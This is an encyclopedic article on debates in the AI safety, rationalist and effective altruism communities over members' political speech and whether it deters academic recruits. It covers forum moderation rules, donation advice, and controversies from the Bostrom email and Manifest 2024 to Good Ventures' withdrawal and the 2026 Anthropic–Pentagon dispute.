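# Political speech norms in the AI safety community and the recruitment of academics

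## The dispute and the people in it

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. The people who work on it disagree about what members of their community should say publicly about politics. The disagreement is partly about principle and partly about recruitment. Some believe that political talk by prominent people in the field keeps university researchers from joining, and others doubt it.

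A professor of machine learning might consider working on alignment, the technical part of AI safety, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Before giving a doctoral student a thesis topic in the area, she might look up the field's best-known people online. She would find their papers and, on the same accounts, their views on immigration, feminism or race. Would seeing those views change what she does next? If so, should anyone ask those people to post less?

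Members hold three main views on political speech. The restraint view is that people who represent AI safety should avoid off-topic political speech, meaning public statements on political matters unrelated to AI. The open-expression view is that members should be free to discuss any topic in public, because good thinking depends on it. The exclusion view is that ordinary political speech is acceptable, but the community should refuse a platform to certain views, such as racism.

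Much of the dispute depends on guesses about outsiders. One guess concerns reputational spillover, in which one member's words change how outsiders judge the whole field. The worry about recruitment adds a selection effect, which is a change in who joins or stays rather than in how existing members behave. Selection effects are hard to study because the people who matter most are absent. A professor who is put off by what she reads online and returns to her old research doesn't complain, and nobody in the field learns that she was interested.

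### The overlapping communities

LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and AI. It grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot for technical work. Newcomers must win the trust of existing members to join, and a job in alignment is not enough. The rationalist community is the group of people that formed around LessWrong and its writings on reasoning and AI risk. Many of them also read Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and is now a main source of AI safety funding.

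Money, jobs and friendships connect these groups. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a field whose funders and researchers often share offices, social circles and sometimes homes, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the best-known funder with ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI, including universities. It is also Transformer's primary funder, so the article's criticism comes from inside the same circle. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the field's culture with colleagues at Princeton University, argues that the overlapping communities have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". In her account, career advice, web forums, forecasting, prize competitions and research hold it together.

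"Merged" is a fair description of shared institutions, but a less accurate one of what members care about. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment and about 125 alignment researchers. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but wrongly predicted that other effective altruists would put AI risk near the top. If members misjudge their own movement this badly, a professor outside it is unlikely to do better. She may well assume that a LessWrong post on an unrelated subject represents the AI safety community. That mistake would be partly understandable, since the site publishes alignment research alongside posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics".

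### Five kinds of speech

People who argue about "politics" in AI safety often have different things in mind.

Nobody in the field can avoid political speech about AI policy. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay in favour of restraint, treats computing-power rules, licensing and treaties as the movement's actual business and calls them "load-bearing politics". The essay calls for more speech on these subjects and for silence only on other political topics, which it labels "hobby politics". Speech about AI policy can still mark the speaker as partisan. The essay observes that, to Americans, a call to regulate technology companies sounds left-wing and a call to beat China sounds right-wing.

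Off-topic partisan opinion, or hobby politics, covers subjects such as immigration, feminism, the Middle East, and whether San Francisco should build more housing. Most of what advocates of restraint ask for concerns these subjects. The line between them and AI policy is less clear than the two labels suggest. One reader replied to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* that many people in the movement trace these problems and AI risk to the same root cause, such as a general failure of societies to coordinate.

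Taboo empirical claims are statements about how the world is that many hearers find offensive or dangerous to voice. The standard example is the claim that genes explain differences in average intelligence between racial groups. A person can make that claim without belonging to a political party and regard it as a scientific question, while a colleague from one of the groups concerned may hear it as a judgement on whether she belongs in the community. Read literally, a norm against partisan posting would not prohibit the claim, while a norm against racism would permit the housing posts. The restraint and exclusion views would therefore prohibit different things in practice, even though people who hold either one may complain about the same person.

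A political donation involves no public statement, but it can become as visible as a post. In the United States, campaigns for federal office must report the names of people who give them more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the records. A donation can also fall under AI policy, if the donor gives to a candidate because of that candidate's AI bill. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* proposes that safety organisations endorse nobody, with a possible exception for endorsements that concern AI safety itself.

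Choosing speakers for an event shifts responsibility from the person who holds a view to the organiser who invites him. The organiser may disagree with the guest on nearly everything, and may have invited him to talk about something harmless, but attendees see only his name on the programme. The exclusion and open-expression camps disagree about, among other things, whether attendees should read the invitation as an endorsement, and a rule about what members post would not settle that.

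### Why academics matter and how they enter

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent workers were in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author counted organisations and estimated their staff, a method that works better for non-profits that list their staff than for professors who work on AI safety part-time. In a comment on a forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the same author suspected that the number of academics in AI safety, who are harder to count, had grown faster than the number of people at new effective altruist organisations.

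At that size, a few dozen more professors would make a real difference, since each trains students and reviews papers. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students. Supervisors are harder to find, and the demand for them has drawn some established language researchers into interpretability. Transformer's article also argues that peer review and years of training, though slow, expose ideas to outside criticism and earn scientists public trust, and that a field that has built its own institutions goes without much of both.

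Academics, from doctoral students to professors, enter alignment by several routes, some of which require them to meet more of the community than others.

Training programmes involve the most contact. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from non-profits such as Redwood Research. Fellows currently receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing resources and free housing. In its call for summer 2026, MATS described a twelve-week programme in Berkeley, London or online, and said it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and roughly 80% of recent applicants got one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Effective altruism's main website also advertises the fellowship,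 as *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, so some applicants will have encountered the movement before they meet a mentor.

Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. These figures make it hard to argue that members' political speech has severely reduced recruitment overall. They don't show whether it has discouraged some kinds of people from applying, which is the effect in dispute, because they cover only people who applied.

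Working in a university lab requires less contact. A professor can assign part of an existing group to alignment research, or a university can host a dedicated centre, as Berkeley has done since 2016 with Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. But the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and no university has the 100,000 or more specialised chips needed to train a leading model in 2025. In return, professors choose their own research questions and can publish without a company's approval.

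Academics ordinarily come across a new field at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, the large annual meetings of machine-learning research. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for work on the newest models. Many AI safety researchers therefore post their results online first, and Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. An academic who wants to keep up has to follow personal accounts, where researchers can post about anything. If the field spread its results through journals, the professor could follow the research without also seeing researchers' opinions on subjects such as feminism.

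Government grants would let a newcomer stay fully independent of the community, but US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer. Most organisations in the field turn instead to donors who worry about advanced AI, and those donors very often have ties to effective altruism. A professor who entered the field through her own lab may therefore still encounter the community when she needs money.

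### Members' politics in surveys

The most often quoted statistic comes from AE Studio's 2024 survey. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, posted later that year, the company wrote that over 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in its sample identified as something other than conservative. The roughly 375 respondents included only two conservative effective altruists and four conservative alignment researchers. Those four were just over 3% of the approximately 125 alignment researchers, so the figure for that group alone is closer to 97%.

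The respondents who weren't conservative also differed in their politics. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with only about 55% of the alignment researchers, and many in both groups wrote in their own labels. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. This method tends to miss academics who do alignment work but don't read those forums. The finding was also useful to the company, which was pitching alignment to Republican lawmakers and wanted others to join in. The survey predates Donald Trump's return to the presidency and much of the field's growth, so it is best treated as a historical record.

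Surveys of the rationalist community are larger and somewhat newer. LessWrong's *Surveys* page lists polls of the forum's users from 2009 up to a census that opened in December 2025, but the Astral Codex Ten survey draws far more people. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 respondents, of whom 7.4% viewed Trump favourably, up from 4.3% a year earlier. The organiser of the recent LessWrong censuses, who writes as Screwtape, compared these readers with the American public in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025):

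| Party affiliation | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 65% | 28% |
| Republican | 10% | 26% |
| Independent | 3% | 44% |
| Other | 22% | 3% |

Screwtape warns that an AI model wrote much of the code behind the comparison and that readers should be suspicious of it. Differences in the wording of the question between the two surveys probably explain some of the gap among independents. Astral Codex Ten readers are at best a stand-in for the rationalist community, and a poor one for the AI safety community, since 35% of them said they were not very worried, or not worried at all, about existential risk from AI.

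Still, both surveys indicate that conservatives are scarce in these communities. They are also scarce at American universities, so a professor at one would find the average member's party loyalties unremarkable. If something in the community's speech puts her off, those loyalties are unlikely to be the reason. Questions about party also don't capture the taboo empirical claims at all, since a loyal Democrat can hold and post a view on race and intelligence that most Democrats would find repugnant.

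The opinions she reads online may not be typical of members anyway. The comments on Alexander's posts about crime gave him the impression that all but a few of his readers wanted harsh punishment. But in a survey open to all Astral Codex Ten readers, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times.

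## The speech rules the community has had since 2007

The community's oldest rule about political speech began as advice to people writing about reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that preceded LessWrong. Yudkowsky argues that once people know which side they are on in politics, they support every argument that favours it and attack every argument that doesn't, even if they weigh evidence calmly in their jobs as scientists. He attributes this to evolution, because being on the wrong side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed. If a writer illustrates a point about logic with a current political example, readers will therefore defend their side and miss the point. Yudkowsky recommends choosing another subject or, if the point is about politics, an example as remote as Louis XVI.

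Yudkowsky's example of what to avoid comes from AI. Researchers who study how a program should handle rules with exceptions have a standard puzzle: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky asks rhetorically whether the aim was to make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses and discourage them from entering the field. He offers no evidence that the puzzle ever put anyone off, but his question is an early version of the worry about recruitment, with conservatives as the people who stay away.

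In the essay, Yudkowsky calls politics an important subject for people to apply their rationality to, and he denies that he wants anyone to be apolitical. He says a writer whose topic is attempts to ban evolution from schools should discuss them, but without blaming the whole Republican Party. He objects to gratuitous digs, which please some readers and alienate others for no gain.

### How the advice became a taboo

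Many readers remembered only the title of "Politics is the Mind-Killer". By January 2012, a LessWrong user called thomblake thought the site had drifted into a general "no-politics" norm, and he admitted to taking the message too far himself. He proposed in *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (2012) that readers shouldn't downvote a post that bore directly on rationality just because it was political. He also suggested that activists who came to argue could go to a separate discussion thread.

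Some users who replied had become attached to the taboo. One called it among the best things about LessWrong and warned that anyone who expects their political point not to start a sprawling, harmful argument is probably wrong. Another predicted that a politics thread would do damage outside the thread, because users would learn one another's loyalties and then vote along those lines on every other subject. A different user, who had no wish to debate the president's latest speech, complained that a vocal group treated feminism, the purpose of juries, and democracy versus authoritarianism as off limits, which made some real problems very difficult to discuss. A taboo that broad goes far beyond the 2007 essay, which one commenter pointed out was Yudkowsky's advice and never the blog's official policy.

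Nobody seems to have written the taboo down. Users enforced it by downvoting. In a 2020 discussion, one person recalled "basically just a ban" during the previous presidential election, while another remembered people voluntarily following an unspoken norm.

In *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, tried to recover the original advice. He wrote that people had passed on the phrase "politics is the mind-killer" without its reasoning, and that some took it to mean that politics is bad. So he republished nearly the whole essay under a title that stated its practical advice. Arnold took no position on whether the wider taboo had been good for the site. He had defended it in the 2012 discussion, and in 2021 he still thought it might be wise for a website about rationality to stay away from politics.

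A commenter on Arnold's post suggested another reason why the slogan had spread. In the commenter's view, some newcomers wanted to talk about politics but lacked the skill to do it well, and users sometimes told them that politics kills minds in general because this was more polite than criticizing their ability.

### Two claims about what politics does to a forum

People who defend these rules make two different claims. The first, which is Yudkowsky's, is that politics makes people reason worse, and this would be true even in a group of careful thinkers that nobody new joined. The second is that political topics attract people who reason worse, so a forum declines even if none of its existing members change. In the terms of the recruitment debate, this second claim describes a selection effect.

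LessWrong's moderators made the second claim in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, which they posted in January 2020, a presidential election year. They imagine a forum of people who care only about rationality. Newcomers whose interest is 80% in rationality and 20% in politics join and begin to discuss politics with one another. Their conversations attract people whose interest is 60% in rationality and 40% in politics, and the process can run out of control. The percentages are illustrative.

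One reader asked for links to past election-year discussions that had gone wrong, and another could remember only the occasional partisan visitor, never a swarm. The lack of examples is weak evidence against the moderators, because LessWrong had discouraged politics for years and this may have prevented an influx. Yudkowsky's essay gives no better evidence for its claim, since it cites no studies and treats the evolutionary explanation as obvious.

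The two claims call for different rules. If politics makes everyone reason worse, even trusted veterans should avoid it. If the danger comes from the people it attracts, veterans can discuss politics freely where newcomers won't easily come across it. LessWrong's moderators lean towards the second rule. One of them wrote under the election notice that political discussion between long-time members is generally good and productive when few others see it. Arnold's *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* (2021) similarly asks people to read a series of posts before they discuss politics, and advises new users who came for a political argument to start with other topics.

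The election notice also lists people whom politics might drive away: those who find it dull, fear for their reputations or fear harassment. A commenter on the notice had a more specific worry, that outsiders might associate LessWrong with politically incorrect ideas just because its members argue about them in good faith instead of denouncing them, and that members who feared the association might leave. This is the closest that the forum's debates about its own rules come to the concern about academics. The moderators' remedy, however, was to make political discussion harder to see, whereas the commenter wanted to make it safer for the site.

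### How the forums apply their rules

LessWrong shows front-page posts to every visitor by default, but posts on a member's personal blog appear on the home page only to readers who have chosen to see them. When the site relaunched, its *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* (2017) asked members to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page. The moderators explained that such issues spread quickly and crowd out other subjects, are usually set off by passing news, and stir strong emotions that make it harder for people to reach agreement or build skills. They admitted that it isn't always clear what counts as a hot-button issue, and asked users to rely on their judgement instead of arguing about it. Members could write what they liked on their personal blogs.

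The moderators decide which category a post belongs to, and the rule binds anyone who posts on the site. After one such decision drew protests, a moderator explained in *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction* that the rule exists to give users a clearly defined space where they needn't expect political discussion or talk about the community itself. An author who breaks the rule usually loses readers but faces no other penalty. The loss can be considerable. In the discussion under Arnold's 2021 post, a moderator conceded that even many long-time members didn't realise there were posts outside the front page they might want to read.

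The moderators can also tighten or relax the rule. For the 2020 election they reserved the right to hide posts about the presidential race from the home page, the recent discussion feed and the list of all posts, although users could still publish them. They also put one blogger's weekly Covid updates on the front page, while admitting that the updates broke the guidelines. They have since become more relaxed about American politics on the rest of the site, but a political post still has to be fairly timeless and nonpartisan to reach the front page.

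The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar system with a different test. Its policy, *Politics on the EA Forum*, prohibits nothing for being political, though the forum's general rules of conduct separately bar hate speech. Moderators keep two kinds of post off the front page:

- posts for or against particular candidates, including posts that neutrally ask for opinions about a candidate
- posts about policies with only a tenuous connection to effective altruism's main causes, such as a candidate's position on gun rights

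General methods for evaluating candidates can go on the front page, as can policies directly linked to a main cause, such as a campaign to increase Canadian foreign aid. The moderators also reserve the right to make exceptions in extreme circumstances. Their example is a "Destroy Human Civilization" party whose candidate leads the polls in a country with nuclear weapons.

The Effective Altruism Forum therefore chooses front-page posts largely by subject, while LessWrong considers mainly whether a post will start a fight or soon be out of date. A post about a new AI licensing bill would normally qualify for the Effective Altruism Forum's front page, because AI safety is one of the movement's main causes. It might not qualify on LessWrong if the author wrote it in response to that week's news.

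A commenter on the policy pointed out that a test based on subject is hard to apply, because effective altruism has no official list of main causes and members disagree about what is connected to them. Someone who believes that capitalism and the exploitation of animals are inseparable will see a post on economic policy as a post about animal welfare. The commenter also thought that the forum's users were calm enough to handle politics, and proposed a trial period with political posts on the front page. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in a later dispute over the policy. In a November 2024 comment on *Politics and the EA Forum* (2024), he wrote that partisan American politics is easy to identify and clearly hard to discuss rationally.

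Users also impose their own limits. During the 2020 campaign, a user posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about ways to support the Democrats. Within twelve hours, readers' votes had pushed the post's score almost to zero, and the user took it down without a moderator having to act. A few days later, the same user wrote *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* (2020), which attributes the reaction partly to the original post's tone and partly to a misjudgement of what readers thought about party politics. Most of the forum's readers were probably well to the left of centre, so the votes more likely reflected dislike of campaigning on the forum than dislike of Democrats.

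### Advice on political donations

In 2025 members began to warn one another about political donations, a form of expression that happens away from the forums. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* (2025), posted in May, passed on a complaint from several people in AI policy that colleagues had accidentally ruled themselves out of government jobs by giving a candidate less than $10. An administration run by one party may distrust people who have given to the other. Even donations this small can become public if made through online platforms such as ActBlue or WinRed, which list individual donors in their own filings. The post concluded that a donation under $100 may hurt the donor more than it helps the candidate.

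A technical researcher who had consulted roughly seven people in policy went into more detail in a longer October post, *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025). The risk is greatest for the roughly 4,000 political appointees who serve a particular president. The researcher had heard of one person who lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier, and of many similar cases. The researcher had heard no such stories about the approximately 2.4 million ordinary civil servants, whom the government may not legally select by party, but still guessed that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats made a civil service job about 20% harder to get under the Trump administration.

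Public statements matter less than donations in this account, partly because officials may never find them. The post includes a quiz for people wondering whether to stay eligible to work in a Republican administration. It deducts two points for a past donation to Clinton, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris. It deducts one point each for a strongly "woke" or anti-Trump statement that is very easy to find and for an obvious public connection to effective altruism or AI safety. If these weights are roughly right, being known as an AI safety researcher hurts an applicant's chances as much as publishing an angry newspaper column about Trump. But the weights are guesses, and the researcher called the scoring system "kind of silly".

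This advice is voluntary, and the October post was meant to get more people to donate. It argues that only people with a good chance of a government job need to hold back, and that everyone else worries too much. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that for almost everyone the benefits of a large donation strongly outweigh the personal downsides. On the day the advice appeared, another LessWrong post, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), asked readers to support a candidate because of his work on AI legislation. One commenter there admitted to looking up other people's donations out of interest, which suggests that government recruiters aren't the only people who read the records.

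The penalty for ignoring the advice would come from outside the community, mostly from the White House office that vets appointees. Because that office would be judging the applicant rather than the field, the advice offers little support for the idea of reputational spillover.

### Nonpartisan organisations

Some safety organisations have made nonpartisanship part of their identity. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, lists "no partisan politics" among its values. Its reasoning is that people bundle opinions into left and right, and that campaigners should keep AI safety out of both bundles while it still belongs to neither. This is close to the restraint view, but the value describes how the group behaves and includes no penalty for volunteers who fall short. The PauseAI *Code of Conduct* does include penalties, from an informal reminder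 to a permanent ban, but its other measures, such as no-contact orders and support for the people affected, suggest that it is mainly meant to deal with mistreatment of other people. Humans in Control, an advocacy group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, calls itself "cross-partisan" and hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. That label describes whom the group wants to reach but doesn't specify what its supporters may post.

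Tax law also imposes a stricter rule on many American non-profits in the field. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. *Sample 501(c)(3) Organizational Policy for Election Season* (2024), by Alliance for Justice, a group that advises charities, applies this to staff time, events, publications and social media, including staff accounts associated with the organisation. A charity that breaks the rule can be investigated and lose its tax-exempt status. The law leaves employees much freer in their own time, but *Election-Year Tips for Nonprofits* (2016), by the American law firm Venable, suggests that employers consider whether off-duty campaigning would endanger their mission, especially if they work with both parties.

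AI companies have different legal obligations. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that employees may take part in politics in a personal capacity, including by donating to candidates and advising them.

### Where the rules stop

These rules differ most in what they cover beyond an organisation's own website and events. The last column of the table shows how each rule applies to a member who gives political opinions on a personal X account.

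| Rule | Who sets it | Whom it binds | What happens on a breach | Does it cover personal posts on X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's front-page rule | The site's moderators | Anyone who posts there | The post gets less visibility, and users may downvote it | No |
| Effective Altruism Forum's politics policy | The forum's moderators | Anyone who posts there | The post gets less visibility, and users may downvote it | No |
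| Advice on donations | Individual forum users | Nobody | The donor may lose a government job | Only as a minor factor in hiring |
| PauseAI's nonpartisan value | PauseAI | People who act for the group | The value names no penalty | It doesn't specify |
| US law on charities | Congress, with the tax authority enforcing it | 501(c)(3) charities | The charity may lose its tax-exempt status | Only support for or opposition to candidates, on accounts associated with the charity |

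A researcher could therefore follow both forums' rules and still post about immigration on X every day. The moderators who wrote those rules wanted to protect discussion on their own sites. The one who explained LessWrong's front-page rule said that interesting conversations on a personal Facebook feed often gave way to tribal conflict, and wanted the front page to be a refuge from that.

Academics who use X to follow the field's research have no such refuge. Some members want the same restraint on personal accounts, but they would have to persuade the account holders, or the employers and funders who have some influence over them.

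## Controversies over members' speech and what followed

The community's best-known arguments over speech began in places its forums' rules didn't cover: a 1990s mailing list, a Berkeley conference, one wealthy donor's grant decisions, and X. Each time, someone predicted that the whole field would suffer for what a few people had said or believed.

### Nick Bostrom's email

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many academics to the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous. In 1996, as a student, he told a mailing list for people interested in radical technology that he liked blunt and repugnant ways of putting things as long as they were true. His example was a sentence that called black people more stupid than white people. He said he believed it, but that most people would think he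 was racist if he talked like that. He denied disliking black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly, then used a racial slur to show how his words would come across.

Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email, called his use of the slur repulsive, and said he had apologised within a day of sending it. On whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, he said only that the question was outside his expertise and he would leave it to others.

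Many of Bostrom's critics thought the apology was worse than the email. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that people were angry because the new letter, as this user read it, showed that he still held racist views, not merely because of what he had believed 26 years earlier. Another user was more troubled by the pleasure Bostrom had taken in repugnant wording, and wanted him to explain why it no longer appealed to him.

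The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's forum and main conferences, responded with a short statement affirming that all people count equally and condemning Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". Oxford also condemned the email and opened an investigation. According to a letter Bostrom later posted on his website, the university concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

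The Centre's statement split members further. In a long reply that several readers praised, an anonymous commenter agreed that the email was callous and that Bostrom owed people an apology, but thought the Centre's stress on equal worth wrongly suggested that he believed black people count for less. The commenter also pointed out that a gap in average test scores was a mainstream finding when Bostrom wrote the email. In 1996 an American Psychological Association task force reported a gap of about 15 points, which it thought might be narrowing. It also said that the cause was unknown and that there was no support for a genetic explanation, so its report backs Bostrom only on the narrower claim about scores.

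Some people said the movement had lost their support because of the condemnation itself. One person who wasn't an effective altruist had defended the movement for years but now felt much less inclined to. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who describes himself as having Asperger's, warned that punishing offensive remarks would drive away people who, like him, find it hard to tell what will offend. He said he had seen this happen dozens of times in universities.

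Others blamed Bostrom's part of the movement. One member, in a summary of the year that the writer admitted was uncharitable, contrasted colleagues who fought tuberculosis and improved the lives of hens with "longtermists", who focus on the far future and whose contributions, the member wrote, were racist emails and stolen billions. The stolen billions referred mainly to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. FTX had collapsed two months before Bostrom's apology. The comment is a rare first-hand example of reputational spillover. It also shows why nobody can say how much harm the email did by itself, since people who thought worse of effective altruism in early 2023 may have been reacting to the much larger FTX scandal.

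Bostrom kept his post during the investigation. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and he left Oxford. According to the institute's own account, it closed because of a long conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. That freeze began three years before the email came out, so the email can't have caused it, though it probably didn't help the institute's case.

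### The Manifest conference of 2024

Manifest is a gathering for people interested in prediction markets, where users bet on future events. In June 2024 it took place at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Many people from the AI safety and effective altruism communities attended, although Manifest was not an event for either. Two other rationalist gatherings at about the same time drew an overlapping crowd.

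The organisers had invited several guests known for their views on race and genetics, including the political commentator Richard Hanania. In 2023 HuffPost had revealed that he used to write for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym, and he replied that he no longer held those views. A week after the conference, the Guardian published an article about Lighthaven that listed controversial guests. It also covered a lawsuit alleging that FTX money had helped buy the venue. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, denied the allegation.

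The most detailed complaint from inside came from an attendee who wrote under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum. The attendee counted eight special guests at Manifest and LessOnline, one of the other gatherings, whom they associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a term for claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Their main objection was to the audience these guests attracted. They said people would test a stranger by professing an interest in "demographics" or using an edgy word, then steer the conversation towards race if the stranger seemed receptive. They also said that nearly all of the guests and visitors they considered "vaguely racist" went to a party at the home of Curtis Yarvin, a writer opposed to democracy who wasn't at the conference.

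The same attendee had mostly enjoyed the weekend, found people extremely friendly, and would probably go again. They also thought the Guardian was a bit unfair to call the economist Robin Hanson misogynistic, and wrong to present Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates, as effective altruists, since the couple say they aren't.

Other attendees remembered a conference spent talking about forecasting, with no mention of race. Both kinds of account may be accurate, since hundreds of people came, several sessions ran at once, and much of the worst talk happened after midnight, according to the pseudonymous attendee.

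The organisers defended their choices, saying they had invited guests such as Hanania for their interest in prediction markets. They also pointed to their feedback form, on which attendees gave an average of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend. That is a good score for a conference, but it doesn't address the worry about recruitment, because the form left out anyone who stayed away because of the speakers.

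The forum discussion soon turned to whether organisers should refuse guests because of their beliefs about other attendees. The organisers held the conference again in 2025. The clearest documented effect on an individual was that the critic used a pseudonym, fearing that a real name would spoil their future dealings with rationalists. The attendee expected the public to associate effective altruism with whatever happens at such events, and advised the movement to keep more distance from the rationalist community, which one of the movement's largest donors was already doing.

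### Good Ventures withdraws

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, recommended most of the foundation's grants. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some areas, including work to build up the rationalist community. It did not publish a full list.

Moskovitz explained in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he wanted to act on his own values and didn't expect to satisfy people with different ones. Each area he supported, he said, took attention and energy as well as money, and exposed him to criticism. He declined to go through individual decisions because anything he disclosed would give people more to attack, and he complained that the attitude in effective altruist communities was "give an inch, fight a mile".

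Forum users still disagree about how much race had to do with Moskovitz's departure. One believed that he had left over racism in the rationalist community and that Manifest was the final straw. Another said he might think that many rationalists believe in genetic differences in intelligence between races, or might only think that other people believe this about them and want to avoid the trouble. His complaints about attention and criticism fit a concern about reputation a little better than an objection to the view itself, but he could have had both motives.

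Habryka gave a much broader account on LessWrong. He couldn't think of anyone he would credit with creating or shaping AI safety or the rationalist community who could still get money from Open Philanthropy. His list of 13 names included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts. He believed Open Philanthropy now turned down anyone who might say something weird or controversial, annoy its allies or embarrass Moskovitz. He also believed it wouldn't fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party.

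If Habryka is right, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was enforcing an unwritten speech norm. In his description, nobody there would tell a grantee to keep quiet, because the request could cause a scandal. Grantees who didn't keep quiet on their own would get less money, or none. Anyone who wanted a grant would have a reason to post less about politics, and the funder could truthfully deny having a rule against it.

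Habryka had a stake in the matter because Lightcone was among the organisations that lost support. He described part of his account as speculation about people who had reason to hide their motives, and said he was more likely than usual to be wrong. By "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work a person considers most important, and he accepted at least one exception, the researcher Carl Shulman. He thought that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, could probably get money too but had avoided it because of conflicts of interest.

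A sceptical reader offered a more mundane explanation. Open Philanthropy's website listed only two grantmakers for technical AI safety, so perhaps it didn't fund much of that work. Habryka disagreed. He estimated its technical grants at around $50 million a year, in a field that spent about $400 million, and said it was by far the biggest funder. Someone else suggested that the change resulted from the departure of Holden Karnofsky, whom they considered Open Philanthropy's most politically skilful leader to date.

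Another commenter, who was more comfortable than Habryka with funders playing politics, agreed that Open Philanthropy avoided conservative work and worried too much about controversy. The commenter thought this caution hadn't worked, because many policy experts and journalists still had a low opinion of Open Philanthropy, and some disliked its secrecy and its dependence on a single billionaire. If so, strictness about grantees' speech may have led to other criticism of the funder, even if it prevented some.

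The loss of money is well documented. Lightcone had to appeal to the public, and at the end of 2024 it set out to raise $3 million. The effect on academics was probably small. The sceptical reader looked through Open Philanthropy's remaining technical grants and found that most went to MATS, a few safety organisations and "some scattered academics". A professor with no ties to the rationalists could still apply for alignment research funding.

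### Effective altruism as a political target

The quarrels up to 2024 took place mostly among people who knew one another. In 2026 the American government joined in.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked the Defense Department to promise that it wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded unrestricted use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that on 27 February Trump called the company "Leftwing nut jobs" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials normally reserve that label for foreign adversaries, and it could prevent military suppliers from working with the company. In his post about the decision,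 Hegseth accused Anthropic of cloaking its position in the rhetoric of effective altruism.

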